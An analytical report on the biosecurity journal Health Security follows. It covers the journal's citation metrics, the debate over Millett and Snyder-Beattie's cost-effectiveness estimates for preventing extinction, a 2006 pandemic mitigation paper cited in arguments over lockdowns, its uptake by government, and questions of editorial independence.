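Adams, Arrazola and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Agnostic Epidemiology and Surveillance in US Public Health Agencies*, argue that health agencies need more investment in epidemiologists, training and data systems before they can use the new methods. They also note that agencies already have some ways to detect an outbreak without knowing its cause, such as syndromic surveillance, which tracks symptoms among people seeking care.

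The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) warns that officials have no standard framework for answering "Should I be worried?" and "What should I do?" when sequencing turns up something strange. More staff wouldn't solve this problem. The Center cites a 2024 paper in the journal by Awan and colleagues on how technical results reach decision-makers in a form they can't easily use. Developers also need to know what an alarm will lead to, because the number of acceptable false alarms depends on it. A health agency might cope with thousands a year if each only led to a repeat test, but even a few would be too many if each closed an airport.

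## How much weight does the journal carry in biosecurity policy?

*Health Security* ranks in the middle or lower on most citation measures, but people far outside public health argue over a few of its papers. There is much less evidence that governments have acted on what it publishes.

### Citations

The best-known measure of a journal's standing is the impact factor, which the data company Clarivate publishes each June. It is roughly the number of citations a journal's recent papers receive in a year, divided by the number of those papers. For the 2024 figure, Clarivate counted citations made in 2024 to anything a journal had published in 2022 and 2023, according to MDPI's *Vaccines Receives an Updated Impact Factor of 3.4* (2025).

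The latest official impact factor available for Health Security is 3.3, for 2022. The 2015 figure was 1.043, according to the publisher's page from early 2017. The pandemic probably explains much of the increase, because the 2022 figure covers papers from 2020 and 2021, when researchers were heavily citing work on COVID-19. Clarivate has released three newer sets of figures, so the current number could be quite different.

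The *Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a younger competitor, received its first impact factor, 3.5, on June 17, 2026, according to KeAi's *Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity Achieves CiteScore 8.2 and First Impact Factor* (2026). That is about the same as the impact factor of *Health Security*, but the two figures are for different years. The gap is much wider in CiteScore, a similar average that uses the Scopus database and covers a longer period. KeAi reports a CiteScore of 8.2 for its journal, while Researcher.Life, an aggregator whose page is undated, lists 3.1 for *Health Security*.

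Journal Metrics calculates its own two-year average from OpenAlex data and gives *Health Security* a score of 1.1 for 2026, which ranks it 4,198th of 6,272 medical journals. The score isn't comparable with an impact factor, partly because the two use different databases.

Figures that compare each paper with others of the same type, year and field are more informative. Among the 313 works from 2021 to 2024, the median paper received about 14 percent fewer citations than the average for its field. A few heavily cited papers pull that average up, so most papers in any field fall below it. The journal does well at the top end. Of the 313 works, 47 (15 percent) are among the most-cited tenth of comparable papers, compared with about 31 expected at the usual citation rate. Five are in the top 1 percent, compared with about three expected.

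All these measures count citations in papers, but many of the journal's intended readers don't write papers. If a hospital planner changes an evacuation plan after reading a case study, OpenAlex doesn't record the change. Reference material can also be useful without attracting much debate. In 2016, for example, the journal published a tally by Boddie, Watson and Sell of US government spending on health security, which gave other writers a total they would otherwise have had to assemble from many agencies' budgets.

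Citation counts also treat criticism and praise alike, which matters for one of the journal's most debated papers.

### What is it worth to prevent extinction?

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether governments should spend money to reduce the small chance that a biological weapon could wipe out humanity. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023), one of the paper's main critics, calls it the most-cited discussion of existential risk from biology.

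Past incidents are a partial guide to the risk of smaller attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found about one bioterrorism incident a year, usually with few or no casualties, and 18 known or possible cases of states using biological weapons between 1915 and 2000. Human extinction has no precedent, so they estimated that risk in three ways.

Participants surveyed at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2 percent for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05 percent for a natural pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a range of 0.05 to 2 percent per century.

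In a 2015 risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent annual chance that a US laboratory accident with an enhanced pathogen would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of such work. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an extinction risk of 0.00016 to 0.008 percent over a century.

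Deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by a constant factor. For biological and chemical terrorism, that factor is about three. Extending the pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, and assuming that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction, gives an extinction risk of 0.014 percent per century. A similar calculation for war gives 0.005 percent.

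They then worked out what it would cost to save one year of life:

cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is the money spent, *N* the number of events expected in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each event and *R* the share of the risk that the money removes. They set *C* at $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing health systems worldwide up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. They set *R* at 20 percent for ordinary biological threats, following a World Bank estimate for pandemics, but at only 1 percent for extinction, since an attacker aiming for extinction would design around medical defenses. They calculated *L* for extinction by assuming that humanity would otherwise continue at 10 billion people for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, which gives roughly 10^16 life-years.

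At the low end of the laboratory estimate, *N* is 0.0000016. Multiplying that by 10^16 and by 0.01 gives 160 million life-years, so spending $250 billion works out to about $1,600 per life-year. At the high end, *N* is 0.00008 and the cost falls to $31 per life-year.

For a disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people once a century, a 20 percent reduction would save 100,000 to 1 million life-years, counting 50 years per life. With the same money, each life-year would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million, so preventing extinction looks at least 100 times cheaper, even on the paper's least favorable estimate.

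Nearly all of that advantage comes from counting benefits to people who have not yet been born. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation for officials who care mainly about the present and near future, discounting later benefits by 5 percent a year. With the survey estimate, the cost was $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, within the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. It was $190,000 to $500,000 with the power-law estimate and $330,000 to $16 million with the laboratory estimate, so on those figures ordinary health care is better value. The short-term case therefore depends on the survey, which was informal and did not correct for who chose to answer.

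Their recommendations were more cautious than the headline numbers. They called for more research before governments committed large sums, and for cheap contingency plans for the worst cases. They also favored diagnostics that work without prior knowledge of the pathogen, seven years before the journal's special feature on that subject. They noted that the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organization that enforces the chemical weapons treaty had a budget of about $77 million.

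### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but objects that the calculation leaves out every other way humanity could go extinct. Saving people from a biological weapon is worth less if nuclear war or something else is likely to kill their descendants soon afterward.

Suppose the total risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, a level that several prominent writers on the subject roughly accept. Humanity would then last five more centuries on average, instead of 10,000. With 10 billion people alive at a time, each century contains 10^12 life-years, so a 1 percent cut in this century's biological risk saves

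10^12 × 0.01*b* / *r*

life-years, where *b* is the biological risk per century and *r* is the total risk. At *r* = 0.2, every cost in the original paper rises by a factor of about 2,000. At *r* = 0.01, it rises by a factor of 100.

| Estimate | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 1% | Total risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $3,000–$150,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
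| Power law | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. His figures for the survey estimate mistakenly start from 0.005 extinctions per century, where the original has 0.0005. Correcting this raises his highest cost at 20 percent total risk from $1,000 to $10,000, which strengthens his objection.

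Thorstad also reads the original paper as applying the 1 percent cut to every future century. That seems wrong, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their $250 billion as buying one century of protection. The figures in the table are based on a cut in this century only, so they are the fairer comparison.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* made existential risk widely known, discussed *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* online. He agreed that if the risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to just "large". But he thought the assumption that the risk stays high was more contentious than the assumption that humanity lasts as long as a typical species. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, and even a 1 in 400 chance of matching it would give humanity an expected future of more than a million years.

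Ord's arithmetic is sound, but his result depends on a small chance of an extremely long future, as he recognized. He suggested that a better criticism would ask whether anyone should choose policies by averages that depend so heavily on unlikely outcomes. A health ministry might well reject that way of choosing policies. The dispute continued in December 2025, when Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defended the case for reducing extinction risk in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

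Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, also argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave little credible support for their probability estimates, and that many of their estimates were still far below those of leading effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30, about 400 times the upper end of the laboratory estimate.

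The complaint about weak support is fair, and the paper largely concedes it. It presents its numbers as order-of-magnitude guesses and warns that the true risk could be many orders of magnitude away. It also leaves out technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build, which it describes as the main source of future danger. The paper is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating the size of the risk.

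### A definition, and a fight over lockdowns

The same 2017 issue carried "Global catastrophic biological risks: toward a working definition", by Schoch-Spana, Cicero, Adalja and colleagues at the center. They defined such a risk as an event, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, so severe that governments and the private sector together could not contain it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead used a threshold of 100 million deaths. A death threshold is easier to put into a formula, but officials can't know the final toll while an outbreak is growing. They may be able to tell that their usual measures are failing. The weakness of the center's definition is that it depends on how well governments respond, so the same pathogen might qualify in one decade but not another.

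An older paper, *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2006), reached a much larger audience. It reviewed what was known about slowing an influenza pandemic and the side effects of trying. The paper, which D. A. Henderson co-wrote, advised governments to drop large-scale quarantine from serious consideration because the consequences were so extreme. It ended with the general principle that communities cope best with an epidemic when normal social life is disrupted least.

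Fourteen years later, opponents of COVID-19 restrictions took up that principle. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, republished the whole article. The journalist Joe Nocera quoted the article in a Bloomberg column that called long shutdowns of schools and businesses terribly misguided. He returned to it in *The Prophets*, an essay on Henderson for The Free Press. O'Toole, Henderson's co-author, told him that Henderson used to insist on being humble about what public health can achieve, especially over long periods.

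Henderson had died by then, and others disagreed about what he would have wanted. Donald McNeil, a former *New York Times* reporter on infectious disease, estimated that almost 550,000 more people had died in the United States than should have because the response failed. He wrote in an exchange with Nocera in *Letters to the Editor* that he was fairly sure Henderson would have taken his side. Nocera answered that McNeil was ignoring human behavior, which the 2006 paper had treated as a limit on any plan.

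The paper can't settle that argument. It was about influenza, and Nocera had to argue that its lessons carried over to a new coronavirus. Its advice against confining whole populations is relevant to lockdowns, but it contains no evidence on how well they worked against COVID-19. The episode is also an ambiguous measure of influence. Critics could quote a respected source, yet many governments imposed the kind of restrictions the paper had advised against.

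### Use by governments

Direct evidence that a *Health Security* paper changed an official decision is hard to find, particularly on AI. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an advisory report on the benefits and dangers of AI in biology, has a chapter that covers the same ground as the journal's special feature on threat-agnostic detection, including AI systems that monitor genetic data for unusual patterns. The feature had been out for months when the report's committee heard from vaccine researchers in August and October 2024. Yet the chapter's discussion of disease surveillance cites none of the feature's papers described earlier, relying instead on other research, including a 2023 review by Brownstein and colleagues. This is only one part of a long report, so it is weak evidence about the committee's reading as a whole, but it suggests that the feature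 wasn't a standard reference on the subject.

US agencies keep track of the journal. ASPR TRACIE, the health department's library for emergency planners, lists Sandholtz and colleagues' review of machine learning with a one-sentence summary. The federal government's public data catalog lists the *Health Security Journal* with a contact at the Department of Homeland Security. These entries show that officials can find the journal, but they aren't guidance and don't show that anyone changed a plan because of an article.

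The center has a much more direct route to government than the journal does. Its director testified on AI in health care in November 2023, and the center's *AIxBio* page lists testimony from December 2025 on biosecurity at the intersection of AI and biology. Between those dates, its staff sent comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, among others. Officials can read the center's recommendations in these documents without opening the journal, so any effect this work has had on AI policy should be credited to the center rather than the journal.

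Neither Millett nor Snyder-Beattie appears among the center's staff on the journal's 2024 masthead, so the debate over their paper resulted more from its publication in the journal than from the center's advocacy.

### Editorial independence

The center's director and staff, who do most of the journal's editing, also publish in it. The clearest example is the 2006 influenza paper, whose authors included Inglesby, already the editor, and O'Toole, the founding editor. The 2017 definition paper's first three authors were all associate editors by 2024, although that year's masthead doesn't show who held the posts in 2017. Rankless, a website that compiles citation data, lists Koonin, Gronvall, Nuzzo, Sell and Matthew Watson as the five most active authors in *Health Security*. Gronvall and Sell were both associate editors in 2024.

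This arrangement doesn't prove favoritism. Biosecurity is a small field, the center is one of its largest groups, and its researchers would probably publish often in any specialist journal. But an editor may find it awkward to reject a colleague's paper, and even harder to reject the director's.

The journal has three visible safeguards. Outside experts review the papers, although a center employee may choose the reviewers and weigh their reports. Most of the editorial board works elsewhere, but Mary Ann Liebert's masthead lists only the members' names and positions, so it is unclear whether they have a say over individual papers. The publisher's page for Health Security also carries a disclaimer that articles express only their authors' views, which protects the journal from blame for an opinion but does not affect how editors choose what to print.

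A rule on conflicts of interest would matter more. Many journals bar editors from decisions on their own or close colleagues' papers and assign those papers to someone independent. Neither the masthead nor the publisher's page for *Health Security* describes such a rule. The publisher may well have one in its general policies, but papers by the center's staff don't show who decided to accept them.

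Outsiders also can't check for bias, because they have no data broken down by author to compare how the center's papers and other papers fare. According to Journal Metrics, the journal doesn't publish an acceptance rate, and too few recent papers have both submission and acceptance dates in PubMed to show how long decisions take.

The journal's funding is equally hard to assess. The masthead names no funders, so readers can't tell from it whether the donors who support the center's research also pay for the editing. Averre, in his 2005 review, and Thorstad both criticized the journal, but neither accused its editors of favoring the center or its funders.
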